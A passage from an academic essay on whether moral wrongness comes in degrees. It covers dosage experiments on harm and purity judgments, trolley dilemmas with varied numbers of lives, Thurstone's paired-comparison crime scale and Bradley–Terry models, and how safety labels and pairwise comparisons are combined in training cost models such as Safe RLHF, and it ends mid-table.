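In Study 1, each person saw only one version of each act. In Study 2, everyone rated both versions, with a short typing task in between. Study 3 used new acts and much smaller amounts, since the contamination idea implies that even a tiny amount should cause most of the contamination. In one harm, Linda pushes a thumbtack one millimetre or one centimetre into a classmate's back. In one purity violation, Bill pours a drop or a teaspoon of sterile urine into a colleague's drink.

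Dosage mattered more for harms in all three studies, but it also had a small effect on purity violations. Rottman and Young therefore accept that the two may differ only in degree.

The studies provide less evidence about whether condemnation rises steadily or jumps, because each act had only two doses, and any two points fit a straight line as well as a step. The 14.6-point rise for harms could come from a steady increase or from a jump somewhere between the small rock and the large one. For purity violations, a jump between nothing and a trace would be easiest to see in a comparison with no dose at all, such as Bill serving the drink with nothing in it, but the studies didn't include one.

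### Whether the doses and the acts were comparable

Harm may grow by different amounts even when the same words are used for both kinds of act. Punching twenty people instead of one adds nineteen victims, whereas inappropriately touching twenty corpses instead of one adds nobody who can feel it. People who care only about harm could therefore react more strongly to dosage in the first case, without having a special way of thinking about purity.

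*The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans* (Adetula, Forscher and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. The replication analysed ratings from 783 people in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania, who judged both versions of all the acts from Studies 2 and 3, with some changes to suit local cultures. The higher dosage again increased wrongness more for harms than for purity violations, but it also increased perceived harm more for harms.

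| Rating from 0 to 100 | Harms: low dose | Harms: high dose | Purity violations: low dose | Purity violations: high dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong | 79.3 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 87.5 |
| How harmful | 76.5 | 83.9 | 77.8 | 79.5 |

Perceived harm rose by 7.4 points for harms and only 1.7 for purity violations, so wrongness may have followed perceived harm. Schein and Gray's theory predicts roughly this, although these averages can't show whether the perceived harm or the condemnation came first.

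The slider's upper limit may also explain part of the flat curve. The purity violations averaged 86.6 even at the low dose, and anyone who had already given an act 100 could not rate the larger dose any higher.

Adetula and colleagues also reanalysed the original American data with a model that allows the effect of dosage to vary between people and between acts. In this model, the difference between harms and purity violations in Study 3 was no longer statistically significant, but the three studies together still showed a difference of 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 11.9). The difference in the African data was 4.6 points.

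In the African data, the effect of dosage varied much more across acts than across people. It averaged 3.2 points, with a standard deviation of 4.7 across acts and 1.6 across people. So it may be misleading to draw a single curve for harm and another for purity.

An older criticism, from Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney, is that the purity violations in such experiments are usually weirder and less severe than the harms. Rottman and Young ran a pilot study with 92 people to match the acts for severity, but they did not match them for weirdness because they regard being unusual as part of what makes an act impure. Weirdness could still matter here, because most people have some idea how much worse it is to bully a colleague every week than every so often, but may have no idea how much worse it is to masturbate with a chicken carcass regularly than occasionally.

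The difference in sensitivity to dosage might shrink if the purity violations and harms were better matched, as a similar difference did in research on intentions. Earlier experiments had found that whether the person acted by accident matters less for purity violations than for harms. Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, tested this with more ordinary acts in similar settings, such as farting in a full lift just before leaving it or pressing the buttons for all the floors. The difference between the two kinds of act was small but still present.

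### Dilemmas with different numbers of lives

In the standard trolley problem, one death always prevents five. We can't tell from this case alone whether someone who refuses to kill one person to save five is an absolutist or has a threshold of six.

In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the numbers of people involved. In their first experiment, 110 people read that Harry could save a group from a terrorist attack with a plan that would kill, or might kill, one or more bystanders. Each person read one version and answered on a scale from −5, "very confident he should not carry out the plan", to 5, very confident that he should.

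| Harry's plan | Average answer | Share who said he should do it |
|---|---|---|
| kill 99 to save 100 | −2.2 | 27% |
| kill 1 to save 2 | 0.1 | 48% |
| kill 1 to save 100 | 2.2 | 80% |
| take a 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 2.0 | 81% |

The share in favour rises by 53 percentage points between the first row and the third. It would be about the same in every row if everyone were either an absolutist or a consequentialist who always saves the larger group. Since people were assigned to the versions at random, the rise suggests that at least around half of them would reject the first plan and accept the third. This estimate is rough because only about 27 people read each version, but a mixture of absolutists and such consequentialists can't easily explain so large a difference.

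Killing 99 to save 100 and killing 1 to save 2 both save one more life than they take, yet people judged them very differently. Ryazanov and colleagues concluded that these judgments depend on the ratio of lives saved to lives taken. In two further experiments, they kept the ratio at two to one and compared killing 1, 10 and 100 people. The shares in favour were 49%, 48% and 59% for a brief story like Harry's, and 80%, 80% and 77% for a more detailed one about intercepting a missile. These experiments were too small to detect modest differences, but their results fit a threshold that rises with the number of victims better than one fixed at, say, fifty extra lives.

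Whether deaths were certain or only possible mattered for the people the missile threatened, but not for the bystanders. In one study, 616 people judged a 1% chance of killing 100 bystanders about as acceptable as the certainty of killing one. In another, with 603 people, intercepting the missile was certain to kill the bystanders. When the missile was certain to hit the people it threatened, 84% favoured intercepting it. When it had a 1% chance of hitting a group a hundred times as large, only 40% did, although the expected number of deaths was the same.

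An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that judgments don't always follow expected harm either. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that people judged raising a risk of harm from 25% to 50% differently from raising it from 50% to 75%, though both are increases of 25 points. So even if condemnation rises with the risk, it need not rise at a constant rate.

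Numbers and probabilities also affected judgments in a 2010 experiment by Shenhav and Greene, which Ryazanov and colleagues describe. But participants chose which of two groups to save, and nobody had to break a rule against killing. The result therefore shows that people count lives, but not that the count can override a rule.

Participants in the 2023 experiments judged what Harry should do, not what he may do. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found that people judge a sacrifice more harshly when asked whether someone should make it than when asked whether it is impermissible. Some participants who said that Harry should not kill one person to save two may therefore have thought that he was allowed to. The scale was designed to measure confidence because, on many moral theories, an act can't be more or less right. An answer of 2 means that the participant was fairly sure Harry should act, not that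 they thought acting was fairly right.

### Broken rules and protected values

People can think that an act breaks a moral rule without thinking it wrong overall. Bartels describes a case from Nichols and Mallon's research in which billions of people will die of a virus unless someone pushes a man to his death. Of the participants, 68% said that pushing him would break a moral rule, but only 24% said that it would be wrong all things considered. At least 44% must therefore have thought that it broke a rule but was not wrong overall. The size of the catastrophe changed their overall judgment of the act.

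Bartels found a smaller effect with less extreme numbers. In Study 1, 71 students read fourteen dilemmas, including one in which they are hiding from soldiers and can keep the group safe only by smothering a crying baby. On a scale from 0 to 1, their willingness to cause the harm averaged 0.45 when six people would otherwise die and 0.54 when twenty would. It fell to 0.37 when the story with six people included a vivid detail, such as the baby struggling to breathe, so the detail changed the answers about as much as fourteen extra lives did.

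Some people say that no number would be large enough. Baron and Spranca (1997) called values that people refuse to trade off in this way protected values. Researchers test for a protected value by asking, for instance, whether causing the extinction of a fish species would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Anyone who says it would be unacceptable however great the benefits has a protected value for fish species. Rottman and Young cite Baron and Spranca's work as an example of moral judgments that are strikingly insensitive to quantity.

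In one study that Bartels describes, opening a dam would save twenty species of fish upstream but kill two downstream. People with protected values were less willing to open it, and some would not have sacrificed even one species to save the twenty. If their condemnation were plotted against harm, they would look like the strictest rule-followers, with a jump at the first extinction and no threshold after it.

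Bartels doubted that people with protected values ignore consequences. In Study 2, 48 students read about officials who faced choices such as whether to open a dam. One official lets all twenty species upstream die, while another opens the dam, which saves the twenty but kills sixteen others. Students rated their approval of each decision separately on a scale from 1 to 8. Decisions to act averaged 5.4 when students had no protected value for what was at stake. When they did have one, decisions to act averaged 4.3, barely higher than the 4.1 for doing nothing.

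About two months later, 32 of the same students saw the two decisions side by side. In all seven problems, they now clearly preferred the official who acted, whether or not they had a protected value. When they judged a decision alone, the obvious fact was that an official had knowingly killed something, but comparing the two made it obvious that acting led to a smaller loss.

This shows that the same person's judgment can seem unaffected by quantity in one task and depend on it in another. The students' protected values can still be sincere. Someone can refuse to trade fish species for money and still want as few species as possible to die out. They can also approve of one decision more than another while thinking that both are forbidden.

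### How sharp lines can average out to a slope

Most of these results are averages, and an average can rise smoothly even if nobody's judgment does. Suppose ten people judge a wrong that can vary in amount from 1 to 10. The first forbids every amount, the second forbids amounts of 2 or more, and so on up to the tenth, who forbids only 10. Each person rates the wrongness of the amounts they allow at 20 and the amounts they forbid at 80.

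| Amount | People who forbid it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26 |
| 3 | 3 | 38 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 7 | 7 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 |

At amount *n*, the average is

(80*n* + 20(10 − *n*))/10 = 20 + 6*n*

which is a straight line. Yet every person jumps by 60 points at a single amount and is completely flat everywhere else. Ten people whose ratings all rise by 6 points with each unit would produce exactly the same averages.

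A researcher could tell the two groups apart from the individual ratings, even if each person judged only one amount. At amount 5, the people with sharp lines give five ratings of 20 and five of 80, while the others all give 50.

In Ryazanov and colleagues' first experiment, the answers about killing one person to save two averaged close to zero. If everyone had chosen −5 or 5, the standard deviation would have been about 5. It was 2.45, so many people must have given answers in between. The participants therefore can't all have had a sharp line and been certain where it was, but they may still have had sharp lines and been unsure which side this case fell on, since the question was about confidence.

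The same researchers infer that people have different thresholds, but each participant in their largest experiments judged only one scenario, so the researchers could not observe anyone crossing a threshold. Bartels looked at individuals more directly and reports that 48 of the 71 students were more willing to cause harm in the stories with twenty lives at stake than in the standard ones. But each student read different stories in the two versions, so some of these differences will have come from the stories.

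Rottman and Young's Study 2 collected judgments of both doses from each person but reported the average difference. Adetula and colleagues found that the effect of dosage varied little between people. But two doses per act are too few to show the shape of any one person's curve. The dam study came closer, because it asked each person for the largest number of species they would be willing to kill. That question yields a switching point for every participant, whether or not they really have one.

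Averaging one person's answers to a question repeated many times will also make a sharp cut-off look like a slope if that person's sense of badness is noisy, as in the cut-off model. So researchers need to see the separate answers, preferably to a long series of amounts.

### From a slope in wrongness to a line in permissibility

If a researcher did this and found that one person's wrongness ratings rose steadily with every dose, that would be good evidence that the person thinks of wrongness as having degrees, or at least uses the word that way. The person might still draw a line between allowed and forbidden.

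Punching twenty people is worse than punching one, but hardly anyone thinks punching one is allowed. A rise in condemnation from one forbidden act to another reflects a difference in seriousness, and Hurka and most defenders of all-or-nothing permissibility accept such differences. Rottman and Young's participants rated how wrong acts were, not whether they were allowed, and many of the acts were presumably well past any line between allowed and forbidden.

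Ratings that rise steadily from allowed acts to forbidden ones wouldn't settle the matter either. On the cut-off view, they should rise smoothly through the point where the verdict changes, just as the temperature rises smoothly through the point where people start to call a day hot.

A jump in condemnation ratings does not always indicate a moral line. Nine pills may make someone ill and the tenth may kill them. Condemnation of the poisoner would then jump at the tenth pill even if it depended entirely on harm. To interpret a jump, researchers would need to know how harmful people think each dose is, as well as how wrong they think it is to give it.

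In the most useful experiment, each participant would rate how harmful and how wrong the act is at each dose, and say whether it is allowed. Researchers could then test whether wrongness rises more sharply where the verdict changes than the increase in harm can explain. For a killing that saves other people, Hurka's mixed view predicts a jump in wrongness at the point where the killing becomes permissible, while the gap measure predicts none.

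The same experiment could show whether people keep saying that the man with the well is permitted to refuse, even as they judge his refusal more and more wrong.

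## What a pairwise comparison records and what a safe-or-unsafe label records

Most of the dosage experiments asked people for a number, but one person's 60 may be another's 80. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking which of two acts is worse, or whether a single act is allowed. Developers of AI assistants ask raters much the same questions when they collect pairwise comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels.

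### How choices between crimes become distances

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offences, including vagrancy, forgery, arson and homicide. He paired each offence with every other, making 171 pairs, and the students underlined the offence in each pair that they thought more serious.

One student's choice shows which offence that student thinks is worse, but not by how much. Thurstone estimated the distances between offences from how much the students disagreed. If 90% of people think A is worse than B, and only 55% think B is worse than C, then A and B are presumably further apart in seriousness than B and C are.

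To turn this into numbers, Thurstone assumed that the apparent seriousness of an offence varies around an average, as in the noisy cut-off model. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average seriousness of two offences, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ the noise in each. If the two vary independently, the probability that someone picks the first as worse is

*P*(1 over 2) = Φ((*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

We can work backwards from a proportion to a distance. For example, 75.4% of the students thought forgery more serious than bootlegging, which puts forgery about 0.69 units of combined noise above bootlegging.

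Thurstone then checked the finished scale against the students' choices. Seduction, which usually meant persuading a woman into sex with a false promise of marriage, scored 2.273 with a noise of 0.438. Forgery scored 1.562 with a noise of 0.613. The distance between them, in units of combined noise, is

0.711/√(0.438² + 0.613²) ≈ 0.94

This predicts that 83% of the students would choose seduction as the more serious offence, and 82% did. Many other predictions were closer, though a few missed by 8 or 9 percentage points. Nineteen averages and nineteen noise values could not fit 171 proportions this closely unless the choices were fairly regular, so the students as a group seem to have ordered the offences along something like a single scale.

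When the students compared homicide and rape directly, 56% chose homicide as the more serious, but rape scored higher on the scale, which draws on all the comparisons.

### Distances that depend on disagreement

Each student judged each pair only once, so most of the variation was between people. Thurstone admitted that this was a weak point. An even split may mean that most people find two offences about equally serious, or that they disagree sharply. If half of the students had thought abortion was murder and the other half had thought it was not wrong at all, they would have split evenly between abortion and forgery. The formula would then have put the two offences at the same point, although no student would have thought them equally serious.

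Later evidence suggests this is a real problem. In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, Borg (1988) had 80 students compare ten crimes, and Thurstone's model fitted the averages very well. But 69% of the average data combined answers from distinct subgroups, who divided the crimes into sets incomparable in seriousness. Borg concludes that the scale describes a regularity in the population, so it may not describe how any one person thinks about crime.

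Stevens, who devised the standard classification of scales, objected to the whole procedure. He called deriving equal units from variability "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales" because it relies on the assumption that judgments follow a bell curve. Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, quote this objection and reply that the assumption is testable, since the same positions have to fit the judgments of all the items at once. This answers the charge that the assumption is arbitrary, but it doesn't help with the abortion example, where a good fit to the averages could hide two groups with opposite views.

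The method also fails when people agree too much, because the formula makes the distance between two offences infinite if everyone picks the same one as worse. Trynes (1993) ran into this problem with 78 New Zealanders who compared ten crimes, from murder to possession and use of cannabis. So many pairs produced extreme proportions that Trynes had to use a method designed for incomplete data. Intermediate crimes can help. If people disagree a little about murder and kidnapping, and a little about kidnapping and burglary, a researcher can add those two distances to get the distance between murder and burglary.

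### A scale without a zero

Thurstone put the zero of the scale at vagrancy, which the students judged the least serious offence, to make all the other scores positive. The choice was arbitrary, so vagrancy's score of zero doesn't mean that the students thought it was harmless, and forgery's positive score doesn't show that they thought it should be illegal.

The students also had no way to say neither offence was wrong. The instructions told them to underline one even if the two seemed "equally inoffensive" and they had to guess. A student who thought neither vagrancy nor bootlegging should be a crime still had to pick one. If everyone felt this way about a pair, the guesses would split about evenly, just as they would for two offences that everyone found equally appalling.

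*Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) describes a problem that all comparative methods share. People may judge one item more positively than another without finding either attractive.

Comparisons can show that opinion about one offence has changed relative to the others. Thurstone's *The Measurement of Value* (1954) describes high school students who compared offences before and after seeing a film about a gambler's life. They considered gambling much more serious afterwards. But if the film had made every offence seem worse by the same amount, their choices would have stayed the same.

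Pairwise comparisons are limited in what they can show about long-term changes in moral opinion. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the original 171 pairs to 260 college students about seventy years later. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.51. Stone calls the similarity remarkable, although one set of scores accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Stone again put vagrancy at zero, so the scale would not have shown an equal increase in tolerance for all 19 offences.

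The same limit applies to research on sentencing. Francis, Soothill and Dittrich (2001), in *A new approach for ranking crime seriousness*, used paired comparisons to study how judges and magistrates rank offences, and noted that there was no systematic way to measure changes in seriousness over time. Paired comparisons could show that courts had begun to treat burglary as worse than fraud, but not that courts had become equally harsher about every offence.

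### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater picks one item over the other. If a higher score means a worse act, and raters pick the worse of two, the probability of picking the first is

*P*(1 over 2) = exp(*s*₁)/(exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)))

where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Yellott (1977) explains that for pairs this is equivalent to a version of Thurstone's model. The only change is that the differences in apparent seriousness follow a logistic curve, which is very similar in shape to the bell curve.

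Suppose someone adds the same number *b* to every score. The predicted probability becomes

exp(*s*₁ + *b*)/(exp(*s*₁ + *b*) + exp(*s*₂ + *b*))

= exp(*b*) exp(*s*₁)/(exp(*b*) (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂))) = exp(*s*₁)/(exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂))

which is the same as before. In Stevens's formula *x′* = *ax* + *b*, comparisons fix the size of the unit *a*, because a gap of 1 must always correspond to a 73% chance of picking the worse item. They leave *b* completely open.

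Suppose an assistant gives three answers to a question about sharpening a kitchen knife, some with better safety advice than others. It also gives three answers to a request for help stealing a car, some more detailed than others. An answer that scores above 0 counts as unsafe.

| Answers | Scores | Raters who pick the worse answer, gap of 1 | Raters who pick the worse answer, gap of 2 | Verdict with a cut-off at 0 |
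|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharpening a knife | −3, −2, −1 | 73% | 88% | all safe |
| stealing a car | 1, 2, 3 | 73% | 88% | all unsafe |

Each score in the second row is 4 higher than the corresponding score in the first, so raters choose between corresponding answers at the same rates in both sets. Even with a million comparisons within each set, a developer couldn't tell from those rates which set was safe.

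Researchers have to adopt a convention to get definite numbers. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores add up to zero, so both sets of answers would give scores of −1, 0 and 1. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes the same rule and an alternative, measuring every score from a chosen reference item, as Thurstone did with vagrancy.

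In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), AI models read about two people, each described by one past act, and had to choose the morally better person. All 229 acts started with a rating of 1,000, which moved up or down with each choice. That starting number is arbitrary, since a list of 229 atrocities would also have started at 1,000.

### A separate zero for every request

Thurstone's students compared every offence with every other, so only one zero point was left undetermined. If raters compare only answers to the same request, each request has its own undetermined zero point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a request changes no predicted preference, even if the amount differs between requests. As in the proof above, the amount cancels because both answers in a comparison receive it.

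As a result, comparisons of this kind don't show whether the mildest answer about stealing a car is worse than the most careless answer about sharpening a knife. A trained reward model still gives each answer a score, but these scores may not be comparable across requests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute value, since training supervises only the differences between rewards.

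### Looking for a natural zero

Comparisons can sometimes locate a zero if people also judge combinations of items. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone describes an experiment, then still in progress, in which several hundred people chose between possible birthday presents. Some choices were between two presents together and a third alone. In 1957, Thurstone and Lyle Jones published a paper on finding such a zero, which they called a "rational origin".

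Suppose ordinary comparisons put a pen at 0, a book at 1 and a watch at 4, but all three scores need the same unknown correction *b*. If people are indifferent between the watch and the pen and book together, then

(0 + *b*) + (1 + *b*) = 4 + *b*

so *b* = 3, and the presents are worth 3, 4 and 7. The correction doesn't cancel because it appears twice on one side and once on the other. The method assumes that two presents together are worth the sum of their separate values, which Thurstone considered reasonable for a handful of gifts.

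Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960), in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, used choices between lotteries to measure how much four presents were worth, with receiving nothing as the zero point. Their results agreed with those of an earlier experiment that had used pairs of the same presents.

Someone could try this with wrongs, for example by asking whether breaking a lunch promise and lying about the reason are together as bad as stealing a bicycle. The badness of two wrongs may not simply add up, since the lie may make the broken promise seem worse. Even if it did, zero would be the point at which an act is not bad at all. The passenger's refusal to give up the plane seat is probably at least somewhat bad, yet many people would say it is allowed. Finding out where people draw the line between allowed and forbidden therefore requires asking them what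 is allowed.

### What one label leaves out

A rater can answer that question directly with a label, seeing the answers one at a time and calling the three about the knife safe and the three about the car unsafe. But the labels would be the same if the answers about the car had scores of 1, 2 and 300, so they don't distinguish a slight breach from a grave one.

Labels also leave many acts unordered. Suppose someone labels ten of 19 acts forbidden and the other nine allowed. If every forbidden act is worse than every allowed one, this orders only the pairs with one act of each kind, which are 90 (10 × 9) of the 171 pairs. No other split would order more. Someone who labels all 19 forbidden, as many people might with a list of crimes, doesn't tell us which are worse.

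Judging one thing at a time also requires a standard. Thurstone preferred comparing pairs because people use superlatives so differently that one person's "excellent" handwriting may be another's "fairly good". Similarly, two raters may agree on how harmful an answer is but disagree on whether to call it unsafe.

### What the share of "unsafe" votes adds

The votes of many raters contain more information than one label, for the same reason that the choices of many students do. In the noisy cut-off model, the share of raters who say "unsafe" depends on how far an answer is from the line. If *p* is this share, the distance is

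*s* − *c* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where *σ* is the noise and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a distance. For example, an answer that 84% of raters call unsafe is one unit of noise past the line.

Adams and Messick analyse a more general version, in which people sort items into several ordered categories. The share of people who put each item in each category determines the positions of both the items and the boundaries between categories. The zero is still arbitrary, but this doesn't matter, because moving it shifts the items and the boundaries by the same amount.

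Two categories have only one boundary between them, so the share of votes can't distinguish between an answer's distance from that boundary and noise in the ratings. A third category helps because it adds a second boundary. Suppose raters judge two answers as follows:

| Answer | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Second | 31% | 19% | 50% |

Both answers lie on the boundary between "borderline" and "unsafe". Measured in units of each answer's own noise, the boundary between "safe" and "borderline" is one unit below the first answer and half a unit below the second. Since the boundaries are the same for both, judgments of the second answer must be twice as noisy. If raters could only have said "unsafe" or "not unsafe", the two answers would have looked identical.

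Some developers already use vote shares as training labels. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes classifiers that detect harmful text in Polish. Each training label is the percentage of annotators who put the text in a given category. For evaluation, the researchers count a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of annotators put it there. A text that 61% of annotators consider hateful and one that 95% consider hateful therefore have different labels in training but the same label in evaluation.

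A high share of votes doesn't always mean a text is very harmful. Vulgar language is one of the categories, and everyone may agree that a text is vulgar without thinking it does much damage. A veiled threat could be far more serious but get only half the votes because some annotators miss it. The share shows how clear it is to people that a text falls in the category. It measures seriousness only if more serious texts are also easier to recognise.

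Even then, vote shares say little about acts far from the line. Suppose one act is three units of noise past the cut-off and another is five, with the same noise for both acts and none in the cut-off. A group of 20 raters will nearly always call both acts unsafe unanimously. If the raters compare them directly, the combined noise is √2 units, and the formula gives

Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92

so about 18 of the 20 would pick the second act as worse. Labels measure every act from the same line, while comparisons can measure it from another act nearby.

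Clear instructions can make it easier to sort acts into safe and unsafe, but they can also make vote shares less informative about severity. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trained raters, who follow strict guidelines and answer "safe" or "unsafe", from crowd raters, who give their own views on a scale. Suppose guidelines reduce the noise in raters' judgments to a quarter of what it was. An act that used to get 84% "unsafe" votes would then get nearly 100%, and so would a much worse act.

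Mishra and colleagues think safe-or-unsafe ratings are too coarse and scales can capture more detail. But they also point out that some raters use only the ends of a scale, while others give most items the same few scores. In their model, raters may also differ in how severe they find the same item. A vote of 70% could therefore come from people who are all slightly unsure, or from two groups that are certain of opposite answers.

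### What the two formats recover on each of the four views

How much a comparison or a label can reveal about moral judgment depends on which view of permissibility is correct.

| View | What comparisons recover | What labels recover |
|---|---|---|
| A pure category | seriousness, but not permissibility | whether each act is permitted |
| A pure matter of degree | the order of acts and, through disagreement, the distances | which side of a chosen line each act is on |
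| A cut-off on a scale | the order and distances, but not the cut-off | which side of the cut-off each act is on |
| Two separate judgments | which act is more wrong | whether each act is permitted |

If permissibility is a pure category, someone asked to compare the permissibility of two forbidden acts has to guess or answer a different question, such as which is more serious. Thurstone asked about seriousness, so defenders of this view can accept the whole crime scale, but they would say it has no bearing on what is permitted. They would also interpret an 84% "unsafe" vote as showing how widely people believe that something is forbidden, not how forbidden it is.

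For a scalar consequentialist such as Norcross, the missing zero matters much less. An assistant needs to know which response to a request is best, and refusing can be one of the responses that raters compare. The zero may differ between requests, but this doesn't matter because the assistant never has to choose between answers to different requests. On this view, a safe-or-unsafe label would add only a threshold that someone chose for convenience.

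The loss is greater for other philosophers who think that wrongness comes in degrees. Without a true zero, comparisons can't support Hurka's claim that one duty is more than ten times as strong as another. Peterson's scale has two fixed ends, entirely wrong and entirely right. Raters who chose only by degree of rightness would split evenly between two entirely right acts and also between two entirely wrong ones, so an even split wouldn't show which end the acts were at. A two-way label would force an act that is somewhat right and somewhat wrong to one end or the other, but a label with a third option could record it.

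On the cut-off view, the two formats complement each other, since comparisons put acts in order and labels locate the line. Once comparisons have ordered 19 acts, the line can be in any of 20 places, including before the first act and after the last. A perfectly consistent rater could find it with five labels, because each well-chosen label roughly halves the places left. Real raters would need more labels, mostly for acts near the line. If the comparisons cover only answers to the same request, the developer has to find the line again for each request. The line may also move while the order stays the same, as seems to have happened when unethical research proposals became rare.

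If permissibility and wrongness are separate judgments, no single score can fit both pairwise comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels, however much data there is. For example, if raters permit Jamie's refusal to donate a kidney and forbid breaking a certain promise, but judge the refusal worse, a model needs two scores to fit all their answers.

Such crossovers between labels and comparisons would show that there are two judgments, but only if they don't arise simply from whether people see the acts separately or together. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, in which this difference in presentation sometimes did reverse people's judgments. People rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few when they judged the cases separately, but the order reversed when they saw the two cases together.

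Raters usually label answers one at a time but compare them side by side, and that difference could produce a crossover even among people who judge badness on a single scale. A fairer test would show both acts together and ask whether each is allowed and which is worse. If the same people still permitted the act they considered worse and forbade the other, the difference between seeing one act and seeing two could not explain the crossover.

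## How the two kinds of label behave when assistants are trained on them

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published about 160,000 human judgments for training an assistant to be helpful and harmless. According to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), people made the harmlessness judgments by trying to provoke harmful responses from a model and then picking the more harmful of two responses.

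Such comparisons show which of two responses is better but not whether either is acceptable, so a choice between two polite refusals looks the same in the data as a choice between two bomb recipes. In 2023, researchers at Peking University began collecting labels as well as comparisons. They published the judgments as *BeaverTails* and described the training method in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on human judgments scores an assistant's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

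### What the comparisons and the labels each contribute

Raters for *Safe RLHF* labelled each response safe or unsafe. They then compared responses to the same request, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. The cost model gives each response a number, its cost, which should be above 0 if the response is unsafe and below 0 if it is safe.

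Training adjusts the cost model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Suppose raters judged the first of two responses more harmful, and the model gives them costs *C*₁ and *C*₂. The loss for this pair is

−ln *g*(*C*₁ − *C*₂) − ln *g*(*s*₁*C*₁) − ln *g*(*s*₂*C*₂)

where *g*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) is the Bradley–Terry curve, and *s* is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term comes from the comparison and shrinks as the more harmful response's cost rises above the other's. The other two come from the labels and shrink as each cost moves further onto the correct side of 0.

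Suppose the first response is unsafe and the second is safe. The table shows what happens if both costs fall by 2.

| Cost of the unsafe response | Cost of the safe response | Loss from the comparison | Loss from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The comparison fits both rows equally well, and only the labels give a reason to prefer the second. The labels also measure every response from the same zero, so the downsides of responses to different requests can be compared.

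The researchers justify the label terms by imagining a response exactly on the boundary, with a cost of 0. Labelling a response unsafe then means judging it more harmful than the imagined one. On this model, a response with a cost of 1 has a 73% chance of being labelled unsafe. The formula therefore assumes the cut-off view, with the line at 0 and some noise in how labellers judge harmfulness.

Like any single score, the cost can't represent a crossover, in which raters label one response safe and another unsafe but judge the safe one more harmful.

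### The rule that kept safe responses ahead of unsafe ones

The instructions for *BeaverTails* required raters, who could see the safety labels, to rank every unsafe response below every safe one. Any other order counted as "a logical error". Raters could depart from a label only if they thought it was mistaken, in which case they could flag it and rank the response by the label they thought correct. The guides for *Safe RLHF* were based on these instructions, so the same rule probably applied there.

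We therefore can't use these data to test whether permissibility and harmfulness are separate judgments, because whenever a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response, the instructions required an order that fits a single scale.

Some raters might have broken the rule if they could. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which ranged from terrorism and child abuse to political controversy and teaching people to swear. One of the guide's unsafe examples says that most supporters of a certain politician have little education. One of its safe examples gives a false account of an election in Ukraine, which counts as safe because the error doesn't concern safety, law or morality. A rater could reasonably think the false account does more harm than the insult.

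At first, raters labelled and ranked responses in one step, but they disagreed so much about what counted as harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. The researchers therefore separated the two tasks. Having raters label responses first, category by category, raised agreement by about 15%. In the finished dataset, raters agreed on 82% of the safety labels but only 61% of the harmlessness comparisons.

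Comparisons between two safe responses also measured something other than harm, because under the guide a flat refusal is safe but an answer with more advice, facts and moral guidance is safer. A rater who followed it would rank a thoughtful warning about car theft above a bare "no", although neither helps anyone steal a car. A lower cost may therefore partly reflect better advice when both costs are below zero.

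### Whether comparisons can push a safe response over the line

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. Five responses to a request have five labels but ten possible pairs, and with more responses the imbalance grows. The paper illustrates the danger with two kinds of response that are both labelled safe, the second of which raters always judge more harmful. The first has a fixed cost of −0.9. If *C* is the cost of the second, *N* the number of comparisons and *K* the number of labels, the loss that depends on *C* is

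−*N* ln *g*(*C* + 0.9) − *K* ln *g*(−*C*)

It is smallest when

*g*(*C*) × (1 + exp(*C* + 0.9)) = *N*/*K*

With ten comparisons and five labels, *N*/*K* is 2 and *C* is about 0.12, which the paper rounds to 0.1. The second response ends up on the unsafe side even though it is labeled safe every time.

The result no longer holds if the first response's cost can change. With that cost fixed at −0.9, the model can separate the two responses only by raising the second response's cost. When both costs can change, the model can lower them together, which fits the labels better without affecting the comparisons. The table assumes that the first response also has five labels.

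| Cost of the first response | Cost of the second response | Loss from ten comparisons | Loss from ten labels | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
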